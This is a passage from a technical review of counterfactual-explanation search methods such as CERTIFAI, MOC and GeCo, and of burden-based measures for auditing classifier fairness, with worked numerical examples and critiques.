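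CognitiveScale, the company where Henderson and Ghosh worked, built a preference for few changes into its commercial version. Its *Certifai Algorithm Primer* describes a search that uses absolute distance and a "sparsity prior". The company guarantees that the classifier gives each counterfactual the opposite decision, but not that the counterfactual is the nearest one.

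## Turning distances into a measure of unfairness, from 2019

When CERTIFAI explains a rejection, it also measures the distance between the applicant's data and the nearest approved record that the search found. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh proposed using these distances to check whether a classifier is fair. An auditor runs the search for everyone the classifier rejects, then compares the average distances for women and men, or for different racial groups.

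### Burden and approval rates

Sharma and colleagues called this average the burden on a group:

$$\text{Burden}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[d(x,c^*)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the group, $x$ the data of one of its members, $c^*$ the nearest counterfactual the search found for that person, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ the average over the group. A combination of traits can also define the group, for instance black women over 50. Most fairness audits at the time covered each trait separately.

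Unlike approval rates, burden also reflects how far rejected applicants are from approval. To isolate this difference, van Rosmalen, van der Steen and colleagues (2022), in *Bursting the Burden Bubble*, invented 80 applicants in two equal groups and trained a classifier that approved exactly half of each, which satisfied demographic parity. But they had placed the rejected members of one group further from the decision boundary, and a public implementation of CERTIFAI gave that group a burden of 11.6, compared with 4.65 for the other.

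In a second invented dataset, the two measures disagreed about which group was worse off. The classifier approved 57 per cent of one group and 67 per cent of the other, but the burden was 3.31 for the first group and 11.0 for the second. Van Rosmalen and colleagues designed both datasets to produce a disagreement, so the results show that the measures can disagree but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

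Neither burden nor demographic parity requires the auditor to know who would have repaid a loan. *Fairness*, a documentation page for CognitiveScale's commercial version of CERTIFAI, presents this as an advantage because records of past outcomes can contain past discrimination. But an auditor can't use either measure to distinguish mistaken rejections from correct ones.

### Testing one person with race or sex frozen and then free

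Before comparing groups, Sharma and colleagues used the search to look for unfairness towards individuals. They picked 100 people at random from the Adult census data for whom their neural network had predicted an income of $50,000 or less. They ran the search twice for each person, first holding race or sex fixed and then letting it change, and they published the results for three people. Fitness is the inverse of distance, so a higher fitness means the counterfactual is closer.

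| Person | Attribute | Fitness, frozen | Fitness, free | Distance, frozen | Distance, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | race | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 2 | sex | 0.41 | 0.62 | 2.44 | 1.61 |
| 3 | race | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Sharma and colleagues took the first two results as evidence that the network had been unfair to these people, and the third as evidence that it had been fair.

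If the search always found the nearest counterfactual, a rise in fitness would be strong evidence. The free search can return any record that the frozen search can, as well as records with a different race, so any closer counterfactual it finds must have a different race. The classifier must reject the same record with the person's own race, because otherwise the frozen search would have returned that record, which is closer still. The two records differ only in race, and the classifier approves one and rejects the other.

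However, the genetic algorithm may have found a closer counterfactual in the second run by chance. An auditor could check this with one more query, by taking the counterfactual from the free search, changing the race back, and submitting it to the classifier. If the classifier rejects it, race made the difference, but if the classifier approves it, the frozen search missed a closer answer. Sharma and colleagues do not report such a check. They also do not give the race or sex of the three people, or how many of the 100 had a rise, so the results do not show which groups the network disfavoured or how often.

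An unchanged fitness is much weaker evidence of fairness. Changing race adds to the distance, so the search does it only if that reduces the distance on other features by a larger amount. A classifier could therefore give one race a small advantage without affecting the fitness. It could also disadvantage a group through a feature correlated with race, like the red cars in Kusner and colleagues' insurance example. A classifier that does not take race as an input passes the test automatically, since changing an applicant's race cannot change its decision.

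### Comparing racial groups

The group test also works for classifiers that do not use the protected attribute, because the auditor needs that attribute only to sort people into groups. Sharma and colleagues averaged the distances by race for everyone in the Adult training data with the unfavourable outcome. The burden was higher for people recorded as "Black" or "Other" than for the remaining groups. They concluded that these people would have to make more changes on average to get the better prediction, which "could imply that the model has been unfair".

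This result supports only a modest conclusion. Sharma and colleagues show the burdens in a chart but do not state the size of the gap or the number of people in each group. The network is also the one with the implausible 99.2 per cent accuracy. In 2019 they also wrote that their experiments on these data considered only people whose predictions were correct. If they applied this rule to the racial comparison, they left out everyone the network had wrongly placed in the lower income group, who have the strongest claim to have been treated unfairly.

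Comparing the groups' average fitness can give the opposite result from comparing their burdens, although the papers also suggest it, as if the two comparisons were equivalent. Suppose one group has two rejected members at distances of 0.1 and 0.9, and another has two at 0.4. The first group's burden is 0.5 and the second's is 0.4, so the first is worse off. But the first group's average fitness is 5.6, because the person at 0.1 contributes a fitness of 10, while the second group's is 2.5, so by fitness the first group is better off. Averaging fitness is a strange way to measure hardship because it gives most of the weight to the people who are nearly approved.

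### Which people to average over

The definition of burden leaves open whether the average covers the whole group or only its rejected members. The choice can decide which group appears worse off:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected | 50 | 20 |
| Average distance among the rejected | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average over all members, counting the approved as zero | 0.05 | 0.04 |

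Group B is worse off among rejected members, with twice group A's average distance, but group A is worse off over all members because many more of its members are rejected. The average over all members is the rejection rate multiplied by the average among the rejected, which for group A is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

In the 2020 paper, Sharma and colleagues call burden "a nuanced version" of measures such as demographic parity. They explain that each group's score is the share of its members with a negative outcome, weighted by distance from the boundary, which is an average over all members. If every rejected person were at the same distance, comparing these averages would be the same as comparing rejection rates. In their experiment, however, they averaged only over people with the unfavourable outcome, which removes the rejection rate from the result.

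The formula, read literally, also allows a third version, which averages over the whole group. CERTIFAI looks for the nearest record with the opposite decision, so for an approved person it looks for a rejected one. The average would then include how far approved members are from losing their approval, and those who were safely approved would add to the group's burden.

*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) argues for measuring the effort of recourse over everyone in a group, counting approved members as zero. Most earlier measures considered only rejected people, so a system could pass as fair while rejecting many more people from one group. The paper gives the example of two equally large groups, one with 100 rejected members and the other with 1,000, in which the average rejected person faces the same effort.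 On one dataset, a classifier designed to even out the distances required similar effort from rejected people in both groups, but the effort measured over all members was clearly higher for one group because the classifier rejected more of its members.

Another reason to be wary of the average among the rejected is that it can rise when a lender becomes more generous. Suppose that 10 of group B's 20 rejected members are at a distance of 0.05 and the other 10 at 0.35, for an average of 0.20. If the lender approves the 10 who were close and changes nothing for the others, the average among those still rejected is 0.35. The burden has gone up by three quarters even though nobody is worse off. The average over all members falls, as it should, from 0.04 to 0.035.

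But the average over all members also has a problem. It is 0.04 whether a lender rejects 40 out of 100 people, each 0.1 from approval, or only four, who are each 1.0 away and may have no realistic way to obtain approval. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the rejection rate and the average distance among the rejected separately, but the two numbers may support opposite conclusions.

Van Rosmalen and colleagues used real data to train a simple classifier to predict which credit-card customers in Taiwan would default. They left sex out of its inputs and calculated burdens for a random sample of 1,000 people. They interpreted the result as a difference in burden despite nearly equal approval rates.

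| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| Burden among the rejected | 1.38 | 0.940 |
| Burden over all members | 0.046 | 0.049 |

The last row, which multiplies the burden among the rejected by the rejection rate, is not in their paper. It reverses the order, with men slightly worse off. Both comparisons are uncertain because the classifier rejected at most 52 of the 1,000 people at these approval rates, so a few unusual cases could change either average. Van Rosmalen and colleagues also warn that the difference in burden might be a measurement error, because they had no good way to check the quality of the counterfactuals.

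Multiplying by the rejection rate does not always give the group with the lower approval rate the higher burden. In the second invented dataset, the group with the higher approval rate has a burden of 3.7 over all its members, against 1.4 for the other group, because its rejected members are so far from the boundary.

### The same average as a measure of robustness

Sharma and colleagues used the average distance for a second purpose, to measure how hard a classifier is to fool. A classifier is robust if small alterations to an input do not change its output. Since a counterfactual is an altered input that does change the output, a longer distance to the nearest one means a more robust classifier. They called the average distance over all inputs, whatever their group or outcome, the CERScore:

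$$\text{CERScore}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[d(x,c^*)\big]$$

They tested the score on three well-known image classifiers, using 5,000 pictures from 100 categories. They measured distance as the inverse of a standard measure of visual similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, so the lowest possible score is 1. Inception-v3 scored 1.17, MobileNet 1.08 and ResNet-50 1.06. CLEVER, an existing robustness score that requires access to a network's gradients, ranked them in the same order. This agreement is encouraging for a method that needs only black-box access, but it covers only three networks, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals of MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap.

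For tabular data, Sharma and colleagues divided the CERScore by the average distance between two members of the same class to compare datasets. On the diabetes data, the decision tree scored 0.074, the support vector machine 0.387 and the neural network 0.486. They suggested that developers could use the score to choose the most robust model.

A larger distance makes a classifier harder to fool, but it also typically makes a rejection harder for an applicant to reverse. If a bank replaced a tree with a network and its score rose from 0.074 to 0.486, the average person would be more than six times as far from a different decision. Robustness and fairness conflict less when the audit measures the gap between groups instead of the overall distance, since distances can be large but similar across groups. A robust classifier should ignore meaningless alterations to an application but respond when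 an applicant pays off a debt, and a single distance cannot distinguish these two kinds of change.

Search error makes the classifier seem more robust than it is and the applicants it rejects seem further from approval than they are.

The overlap can also mislead anyone who uses the public code. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the function for checking fairness compares the classifier's robustness for different subsets of the data. Unless the user restricts these subsets to rejected people, as Van Rosmalen and colleagues did, the averages will include approved people's distances from rejection. The user could then report a high burden for a group whose members are mostly safe from rejection.

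### Counting only mistaken rejections

A group may have a high burden partly because many of its rejected members really would have defaulted. Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*, therefore looked only at false negatives, people who should have received the good outcome but whom the classifier rejected. They combined two quantities, the share of deserving people in each group who are rejected and the distance these people have to cover. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, a survey of the field, give the formula for the result, the normalized accuracy weighted burden (NAWB):

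$$\text{NAWB}_s=\frac{\sum_{i\in FN_s} d(x_i,x'_i)}{L\cdot N_s^{+}}$$

$FN_s$ is the set of false negatives in group $s$, $x'_i$ is the counterfactual for person $i$, $L$ is the number of features, and $N_s^{+}$ is the number of people in the group whose true outcome is good. The formula equals the false negative rate multiplied by the average distance of the false negatives, divided by $L$. Since $L$ is the same for every group, it changes the scores but not how the groups rank.

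Suppose 60 members of group A would repay a loan, and the lender rejects 15 of them at an average distance of 0.08. In group B, 80 would repay, and the lender rejects 8 of them at an average distance of 0.12. With two features, the results are

$$\text{NAWB}_A=\frac{15\times 0.08}{2\times 60}=0.010,\qquad \text{NAWB}_B=\frac{8\times 0.12}{2\times 80}=0.006$$

The wrongly rejected members of group B are further from approval than those of group A, but the lender wrongly rejects one in ten good borrowers in group B, compared with one in four in group A. By this measure, group A is worse off.

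Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues tested the measure on datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness, and found it more consistent than either the false negative rate or the distance alone. Consistency is useful in an audit, but it does not determine how much a mistake should count relative to a distance. The choice to multiply them makes doubling the error rate exactly as bad as doubling the distance, and the product cannot show which of the two caused a gap.

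In *CounterFair* (2024), Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues used the same product without dividing by the number of features. Their method can also even out burden between groups. (They describe the denominator as the number of "true positives", which normally means only the people whom the classifier correctly approved, but their formula counts everyone whose true outcome is good.) They report a higher burden for women and for non-white people in the Adult data, and for men and for African-Americans in the COMPAS data, which concern whether people commit further crimes. In *Subgroup fairness based on shared counterfactuals* (2025), Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues interpret the COMPAS result as showing that it is harder for African-Americans "to not be recidivists", but the distances measure how much a person's record would have to change for the classifier to predict no further crime, not how hard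 it is to avoid committing one.

Apart from the division by $L$, NAWB is the same as "social burden", a term from a separate line of research. Barrainkua and colleagues take the term from 2019 work by Smitha Milli and others, and define it as the average cost for qualified people whom the classifier rejects, multiplied by the share of qualified people it rejects. Depending on the paper, *burden* can refer to a group's rejected members, all its members, or only its qualified members. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) uses it for the average cost in a subgroup and argues that a single average is too coarse. In *FACEGroup* (2024), the choice depends on the kind of fairness being audited. An auditor concerned with demographic parity generates counterfactuals for everyone the classifier rejected, and one concerned with error rates generates them only for the false negatives.

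An auditor needs to know the true outcomes to use NAWB, but a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Research datasets avoid this problem by recording an outcome for everyone, such as actual income or default. If the recorded outcome is itself someone's earlier decision, such as whether a manager promoted an employee, the measure counts it as correct to reject a person the manager unfairly passed over.

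### Looking at which features change

Two groups can have equal burdens and still receive different advice. The rejected men might need to reduce their debts while the rejected women need to change occupation. *PreCoF*, a method by Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Toon Calders, measures this difference by counting how often each group's counterfactuals change each feature.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe two ways of using it. To test for explicit bias, the auditor keeps the protected attribute among the classifier's inputs and looks for counterfactuals that change only that attribute. If a rejected woman would have been approved as a man with the same data, the classifier discriminates directly. This test is stricter than CERTIFAI's comparison of frozen and free searches, which also picks up counterfactuals that change sex together with other features. It is also easier to interpret,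 because one pair of records is enough to show direct discrimination.

To look for implicit bias, the auditor trains the model without the protected attribute and compares which features the counterfactuals change in each group. Suppose they change occupation for 60 of 100 rejected women but only 20 of 100 rejected men. The model cannot be using sex directly, but it may be disadvantaging women through their occupations. The auditor then knows to investigate occupation, whereas a difference in burden would show only that the counterfactuals are farther from the original inputs for one group.

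CERTIFAI had already counted changes for another purpose, to measure how important each feature was to the network. Sharma and colleagues ran the search for everyone in the diabetes data and considered body mass index and glucose the most important features because they changed most often. PreCoF counts changes separately for each group. *FACEGroup* includes a similar count, called attribute change frequency.

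A difference in the counts is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination. If the rejected women mostly work part-time and the rejected men mostly have large debts, their counterfactuals will differ even under a rule that everyone considers reasonable. The counts also depend on the search. An applicant may have two counterfactuals at almost the same distance, one with a new occupation and one with longer hours, and a slight change in how the distance weights these features can change which one is counted. The counts also do not show how large the changes are.

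### Searching for a counterpart in the other group

Dandl, Pfisterer and Bischl (2022) also used genetic search but kept closer to counterfactual fairness, the causal test of Kusner and colleagues in which a decision must stay the same when the person's group changes. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Fairness* proposed a way to carry out this test when the causal structure is unknown, using a genetic algorithm to search for solutions that meet several objectives at once.

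The search now has to find the person's counterpart in the other group, so that the auditor can compare the two decisions. In the insurance example, a driver's counterpart might differ in car colour as well as race, because the two are correlated in the data.

A useful counterpart has to resemble the original driver and also be believable as a member of the other group. The closest record of another race is the driver's own record with the race changed, but it keeps the red car, so the comparison misses the unfair premium. A typical member of the other group would have a typical car, but might also be 20 years older and live in another city, so a different premium would not prove unfairness.

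Without a causal model, however, data cannot show which differences result from belonging to a group. Car colour might correlate with race because of taste, or because dealers in some neighbourhoods stock mostly red cars. The search can produce a believable counterpart in either case, but it cannot show that the driver would have been like that counterpart had their race been different. The method therefore avoids the need for a causal model, which is very hard to meet, but supports only a weaker claim. *Multi-Objective Counterfactuals for Counterfactual Fairness in User-Centered AI* (Amin, 2023), a short position paper, proposed an extended version with two summary measures of unfairness, but such audits have remained less common than comparisons of burden.

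### Burden as a product score

CognitiveScale sold the CERTIFAI method to companies as a toolkit called Cortex Certifai. AIwire (2019) reported that the new toolkit would give a model a "FICO-like" composite risk score, a reference to the credit scores that American lenders use. Henderson, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Certifai*, describe the finished toolkit. A developer supplies a model and a table of representative cases, and the program queries the model, generates counterfactuals, and rates the model's robustness, fairness and explainability. The explainability rating is higher when counterfactuals change fewer features. The overall trust score, the ATX, is a weighted average of these three ratings and a measure of performance, such as accuracy. Users can set the weights.

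For fairness, the toolkit settles the question of the denominator by giving approved people a burden of zero. It averages over all members of each group and compares the averages using the Gini index, a measure of inequality best known from statistics on income. The score for a protected attribute is

$$\text{fairness}=100\times(1-\text{Gini})$$

A score of 100 means that all groups have the same average burden, and a score of 0 means that one group bears all of it. With two groups, the ordinary Gini index cannot exceed 0.5, so a score of 0 is possible only if the program rescales the index. The rescaled index for two groups is the difference between their burdens divided by the sum. Groups A and B in the table above have burdens of 0.05 and 0.04, which would give an index of 0.01/0.09, or 0.11, and a score of 89. If the program averaged only over rejected people, the burdens would be 0.10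 and 0.20 and the score would be 67. The score would not reflect that the disadvantaged group had changed from A to B.

The toolkit also offers a score for demographic parity, which divides the difference in approval rates by the largest approval or rejection rate of either group and subtracts the result, as a percentage, from 100. With approval rates of 50 per cent for group A and 80 per cent for group B, the same lender scores 62.5 on this measure and 89 on the other, so the result depends on which one the user selects. CognitiveScale declined to recommend a fixed pass mark for fairness or robustness and advised users to choose thresholds for their own application.

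According to CognitiveScale, the Gini index reflects the average disparity between groups, while the other fairness scores use the largest one. Averaging can hide a single disadvantaged group. If two groups have burdens of 0.04 and 0.08, the rescaled index gives a score of 67. Adding two more groups with burdens of 0.04 raises the score to 80, although the disadvantaged group is as far from approval as before. When the user checks several attributes, such as sex and age, the toolkit takes the lowest score as the overall score. This rule is cautious, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's own warning that burdens are not comparable between attributes.

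The conflict between robustness and recourse also affects the composite score. If every distance doubled, the robustness score would rise. The fairness score would stay the same as long as the program calculates burden in proportion to distance, because the Gini index depends only on the groups' relative burdens. If accuracy and the number of changed features also stayed the same, the overall trust score would rise, even though every rejected applicant would be twice as far from approval.

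## Genetic searches with several aims and rules on allowed changes, from 2020

CERTIFAI ranks approved candidates only by their distance from the person's data. Two candidates at the same distance can still be very different as advice. For example, one may change a single feature while the other changes six, or one may resemble hundreds of real applicants while the other describes an unlikely person, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate.

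If the missing properties are added to the score as weighted terms, someone has to decide in advance how much extra distance to accept to leave one more feature unchanged, and the search returns only the candidate that best fits that choice. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the properties separate. Its method, MOC, searches for a set of counterfactuals that balance four aims in different ways, and the user then chooses among them.

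### Four aims

For a person $x$ and a candidate $c$, MOC minimises four quantities at once:

$$o_1=\min_{y'\in Y'}|f(c)-y'|,\qquad o_2=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j(c_j,x_j)$$

$$o_3=\sum_{j=1}^{p} I_{c_j\neq x_j},\qquad o_4=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j(c_j,z_{i,j})$$

The first is the shortfall, the gap between the candidate's score $f(c)$ and the range of acceptable scores $Y'$. If approval needs at least 0.5, a candidate with a score of 0.43 has a shortfall of 0.07, and an approved candidate has none. The second is the Gower distance from the person, where $p$ is the number of features and $\delta_j$ is the scaled difference in feature $j$. The third is the number of changed features. The fourth is the average Gower distance from the candidate to the $k$ most similar real records $z_i$, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Dandl and colleagues set $k$ to 1,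 so this average is the distance to the nearest real record.

These aims cover validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. MOC handles actionability as CERTIFAI does, by letting the user freeze features and limit the range of the others. MOC works best when the bank reveals scores. If an auditor sees only decisions, every rejected candidate has the same shortfall, so the search cannot identify which ones are closer to approval.

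### Sorting candidates into fronts

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

In the earlier example, the lender approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 25, and the applicant earns 30 and owes 10. Suppose the lender's score is 0.5 when the difference is 25 and rises by 0.01 for each unit of difference, so the applicant scores 0.45. Incomes range over 100 units and debts over 50, and the data contain two real records, with incomes and debts of (40, 8) and (20, 5). The distances are half those in the earlier example because Gower distance averages over the two features.

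| Income, debt | Shortfall | Distance from applicant | Features changed | Distance to nearest real record | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 10 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.055 | 1 |
| 35, 10 | 0 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 38, 10 | 0 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 40, 8 | 0 | 0.070 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30, 5 | 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.050 | 2 |
| 45, 4 | 0 | 0.135 | 2 | 0.065 | 3 |

CERTIFAI would return only (35, 10). MOC's first front also includes (38, 10), because it is closer to a real applicant's record than (35, 10) is, and (40, 8), because it matches a real record. The candidate (30, 5) falls to the second front because (35, 10) is just as valid and sparse but closer both to the applicant and to a real record. Among the candidates left after the first front is removed, (30, 5) dominates (45, 4), so (45, 4) falls to the third front.

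MOC does this sorting with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm from 2002. Each generation, it pools parents and offspring, twice as many candidates as there are places, and fills the places front by front. When a front is too large for the remaining places, it keeps the candidates that differ most from their neighbours, as measured by crowding distance. The standard version of this measure compares candidates only by how well they do on the aims, so a pay rise and a debt repayment that do about equally well would count as near duplicates, and one might be lost. Dandl and colleagues add the difference in feature values, with equal weight. Both options are then more likely to survive, and an applicant who cannot get a raise may still learn that paying off debt would be enough.

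Sorting by dominance never removes all the invalid candidates. In the table, the lender would reject (33, 10), yet it is on the first front because no other candidate is as close to the applicant. The applicant's own record would also stay on the first front, since no candidate can beat a distance of zero. MOC has an optional penalty that moves candidates with too large a shortfall behind the last front, with the largest shortfalls furthest back. The penalty would move (33, 10) from the first front to the fourth.

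### Where to start and what to mutate

Unlike CERTIFAI, which starts from random records, MOC starts from records that keep many of the person's own values, and it decides which ones to change by testing each feature's influence. It varies one feature across its range while holding the others fixed, and records how the score responds. The resulting line is called an individual conditional expectation curve. The larger its standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the more often the starting candidates have a new value for that feature:

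$$P(\text{feature } j \text{ starts changed})=p_{\min}+(p_{\max}-p_{\min})\,\frac{\sigma_j-\min(\sigma)}{\max(\sigma)-\min(\sigma)}$$

By default, $p_{\min}$ is 0.01 and $p_{\max}$ is 0.99. If three features have standard deviations of 0.20, 0.11 and 0.02, they get new values in 99, 50 and 1 per cent of the initial candidates, respectively. Because the test varies one feature at a time, it underrates features that matter only in combination with others. The scale is also relative, so the least influential feature gets 1 per cent even if it is almost as influential as the rest. Later mutations can make up for both problems.

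Ordinary mutation adds random noise to numbers and picks categories at random, so it can produce unlikely candidates, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate. Dandl and colleagues offer an alternative that trains a tree for each feature on real data, estimates which values are likely given the rest of the record, and draws the new value from that estimate. After mutation, MOC also resets a few features to the person's original values, which CERTIFAI can recover only by chance.

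On the benchmark described below, the guided start and the conditional mutation each improved the search, and using both worked best. Every version of MOC beat a random search with the same budget of 175 generations of 20 candidates. The two additions produced counterfactuals that were closer to the person and to real data but changed more features. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, describe a package for the statistics language R that includes a new version of MOC. Their tuning again favoured the conditional mutation, but they turned it off by default because it slows the search considerably. The default settings therefore give less protection against implausible records.

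### One credit applicant and 136 candidates

Dandl and colleagues demonstrated MOC on 522 German credit records with nine features. Their example applicant was a 22-year-old woman with little savings who wanted to borrow 5,951 marks over 48 months to buy a radio or television. A support vector machine that was about 64 per cent accurate gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good credit risk, and the target was 0.5 or more.

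MOC returned 136 candidates, of which 82 reached the target. The other 54 were invalid even though the penalty was on. The penalty only makes a candidate less likely to survive into the next generation. The later R package returns the non-dominated candidates from all generations together. That set includes near misses close to the applicant, which would explain why so many invalid candidates remained.

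All 82 valid counterfactuals shortened the loan, and 86 per cent also reduced the amount, while none increased it. Seeing this agreement helps the applicant more than seeing a single counterfactual, because it suggests that the length of the loan is the deciding feature. But the agreement is partly built into the search, since the guided start changes the most influential feature in 99 per cent of the first candidates. A plot of the model's score against length and amount is better evidence. It showed that the applicant had to shorten the loan, or shorten it and borrow less.

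A second example shows that a search with four aims still needs limits on the features. A logistic regression gave a 48-year-old woman in the diabetes data a risk of 0.89. Recourse, the integer-programming software of Ustun and colleagues, returned three counterfactuals, all of which lowered her glucose from 120 to 57 and her age to 28. Dandl and colleagues list six counterfactuals for MOC. Some gave her more options by lowering her body mass index and leaving her age unchanged, but two lowered her glucose to about 3, a level nobody could survive, and her pregnancies from 11 to 6.35.

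The plausibility aim did not prevent this because it averages over all eight features. Glucose values in the data range from 0 to 199, so a glucose value 80 units from the nearest real record adds only 0.05 (80/199/8). One of the two counterfactuals with a glucose of 3 had a better (lower) plausibility value than Recourse's three, 0.05 against 0.09. Dandl and colleagues also write that another of MOC's counterfactuals, which changes only glucose, has lower values overall than Recourse's. It is closer and sparser, but it does not dominate them because its plausibility value is slightly worse, at 0.10.

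### MOC against other methods

Dandl and colleagues benchmarked MOC on ten datasets, training up to five types of model and explaining ten cases from each dataset. Each method could return at most ten counterfactuals per case. They then counted how many of another method's valid counterfactuals were dominated by at least one counterfactual from MOC.

MOC dominated all the counterfactuals from DiCE, a method for classifiers that have gradients. It also did well against Feature Tweaking, which alters a record just enough to change the vote of individual trees in a random forest. Feature Tweaking often stopped too close to the original record to change the decision, so on most datasets the comparison uses ten counterfactuals or fewer. MOC dominated all of Recourse's counterfactuals on one dataset and 92 per cent on another, but only 31 to 66 per cent on the other four where Recourse could run.

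The comparison favoured MOC because it scored every method on MOC's own four aims, and because Dandl and colleagues had tuned MOC on similar datasets but ran the other methods with their recommended settings. The limit of ten counterfactuals put MOC at a disadvantage, since it can return hundreds. For a fairness audit, the comparison with Recourse matters most. Burden depends only on distance, and Recourse often stayed closer to the person than MOC did, doing worse mainly on the other aims. An auditor who has the weights of a linear model still has good reason to use integer programming.

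The benchmark in the R package's paper compared MOC with two other methods, after removing invalid candidates. One was the look-up of existing records used in the What-If Tool. The other was NICE, which takes the most similar real record with the desired outcome and copies its values into the person's record one at a time. On average, MOC's counterfactuals were closer to the person's record and changed fewer features than those of the other two methods, but NICE's were closer to real data. MOC scored best on a combined measure of all the aims, slightly ahead of NICE.

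### Starting from the rejected person

In 2021, Schleich and colleagues built GeCo, which returns to a single score but tries changes to fewer features first. Its starting population contains only the rejected person's record. The first round of mutation produces records that differ from it in one feature, or in one group of linked features, with 20 new values for each. If none of them is good enough, the next round changes one more group in each surviving record. Crossover combines, for example, the best record that changes income with the best one that changes debts. GeCo keeps the 100 fittest records in each generation and stops when the top five are all approved and no new record has displaced any of them.

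GeCo therefore avoids most of the unnecessary changes that CERTIFAI has to undo. Its drawback is that it may start with no approved record at all, so it has to be able to improve rejected ones. The fitness score does this in two parts, and lower is better:

$$\text{score}(c)=\begin{cases}d(x,c) & \text{if } f(c)>0.5\\[2pt] d(x,c)+1+\big(1-f(c)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The distance $d$ is never more than 1, so every approved record ranks ahead of every rejected one. A rejected record at distance 0.03 with a score of 0.48 gets 0.03 + 1 + 0.52, or 1.55, while an approved one at distance 0.90 gets 0.90. CERTIFAI would have discarded the rejected record, but here it stays in the population if there is room, ahead of rejected records at the same distance with lower scores.

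GeCo draws new values only from those in the data and picks common values more often than rare ones. This keeps each new value realistic, but a change can be larger than necessary if nobody in the data has a value just over the threshold. If a feature has many possible values, GeCo may also fail to sample the best one. For this case, Schleich and colleagues offer an optional mutation that revisits changed features and tries values closer to the person's own.

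### Rules that link features

CERTIFAI and MOC let the user set limits for one feature at a time. GeCo has a small rule language, PLAF, for limits that involve several. An analyst could write four rules for a loan applicant:

- treat education and income as a group, so that the search uses only combinations that occur in the data;
- keep gender as it is;
- never lower the age;
- if education rises, raise the age by more than four years.

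For a 22-year-old, the last rule becomes "if education rises, age must be above 26". When a mutation gives this person a degree but leaves the age at 22, GeCo doesn't discard the record. It draws a new age above 26 from the data and adds age to the list of changed features. (In one of the system's own results, a woman who gains a master's degree goes from 49 to 53, exactly four years, so the experiments must have used a slightly looser rule than the printed one.)

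Grouping would also have prevented the mismatch between the two education columns in CERTIFAI's example from the Adult data. However, an expert in the subject has to write all these rules, and GeCo enforces whatever the expert writes. The four years are an assumption about how long a degree takes, and the data provide no way to check it.

### GeCo's results on 5,000 cases

Schleich and colleagues compared five systems on 5,000 rejected cases from the Adult data and the Taiwanese credit-card data, called Credit. MACE translates the classifier into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. SimCF, which they adapted from a method for fooling image classifiers, picks a feature at random, tries five values, keeps the best one, and repeats.

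| System | Features changed on average, Credit | Cases without an explanation, Adult |
|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 1.27 | none |
| SimCF | 2.98 | 1.5% |
| CERTIFAI, reimplemented | 3.15 | 2.1% |
| MACE | 3.39 | none |
| What-If Tool, reimplemented | 3.97 | 2.1% |

GeCo's counterfactuals were also the closest on average. Distance in this test was the average change per feature, with no reward for leaving features unchanged, because some of the other methods did not support such a reward. GeCo's low number of changes therefore comes from the order in which it searches.

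The figures for CERTIFAI are weaker evidence about the original method, because Schleich and colleagues' version started from approved people in the dataset who satisfied the rules, not from random records. For some people in the Adult data, no such person exists. The reimplemented What-If Tool searches the same records and fails at the same rate. The original CERTIFAI could have created a suitable record, though perhaps only after many queries.

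Two conditions made the test easier than real use. Schleich and colleagues switched off conditional rules, such as those beginning "if education rises", because the other systems did not support them, so the experiment did not test GeCo's most distinctive feature. The classifier was also a single decision tree, since MACE took too long on anything larger. A tree can reverse its decision when one value crosses one threshold, which suits a search that begins with single changes. On a neural network, where DiCE was the only usable rival in the reported results, GeCo's counterfactuals were still 4.4 times closer on average.

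Schleich and colleagues also tested GeCo on artificial classifiers for which the smallest valid change was known. These classifiers approve a person only if each of up to 12 features passes a threshold, and the 100 people chosen for the test failed every condition. GeCo always found a valid counterfactual, even when all 12 features had to change, and its distance was always close to the minimum. This is direct evidence that GeCo's search error is small, which the comparisons between systems can't provide. But each feature in these classifiers has its own fixed target, so the search never has to choose between changing one feature and changing another, as it does when either more income or less debt would be enough.

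### Ranking the aims

Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, objected to MOC because it treats validity as just one of four aims, although a record that the classifier rejects is useless as advice, however close it is. They also thought that people would struggle to choose among dozens of options. They didn't see weighting the aims as a solution either, because in one of GeCo's experiments a heavier weight on sparsity had produced counterfactuals that changed a single feature by a large amount.

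Doyle-Finch and Freitas kept MOC's four aims and most of its code but ranked the aims by priority, which is called a lexicographic approach. The search chooses parents in tournaments between two random candidates. The candidate with better validity wins if the gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.01. Otherwise, the search compares them on the next aim, and so on. At the end, a tournament among the whole population selects the one counterfactual shown to the user. Validity always ranked first and plausibility last. Doyle-Finch and Freitas saw no clear order for distance and sparsity, so they tried both orders.

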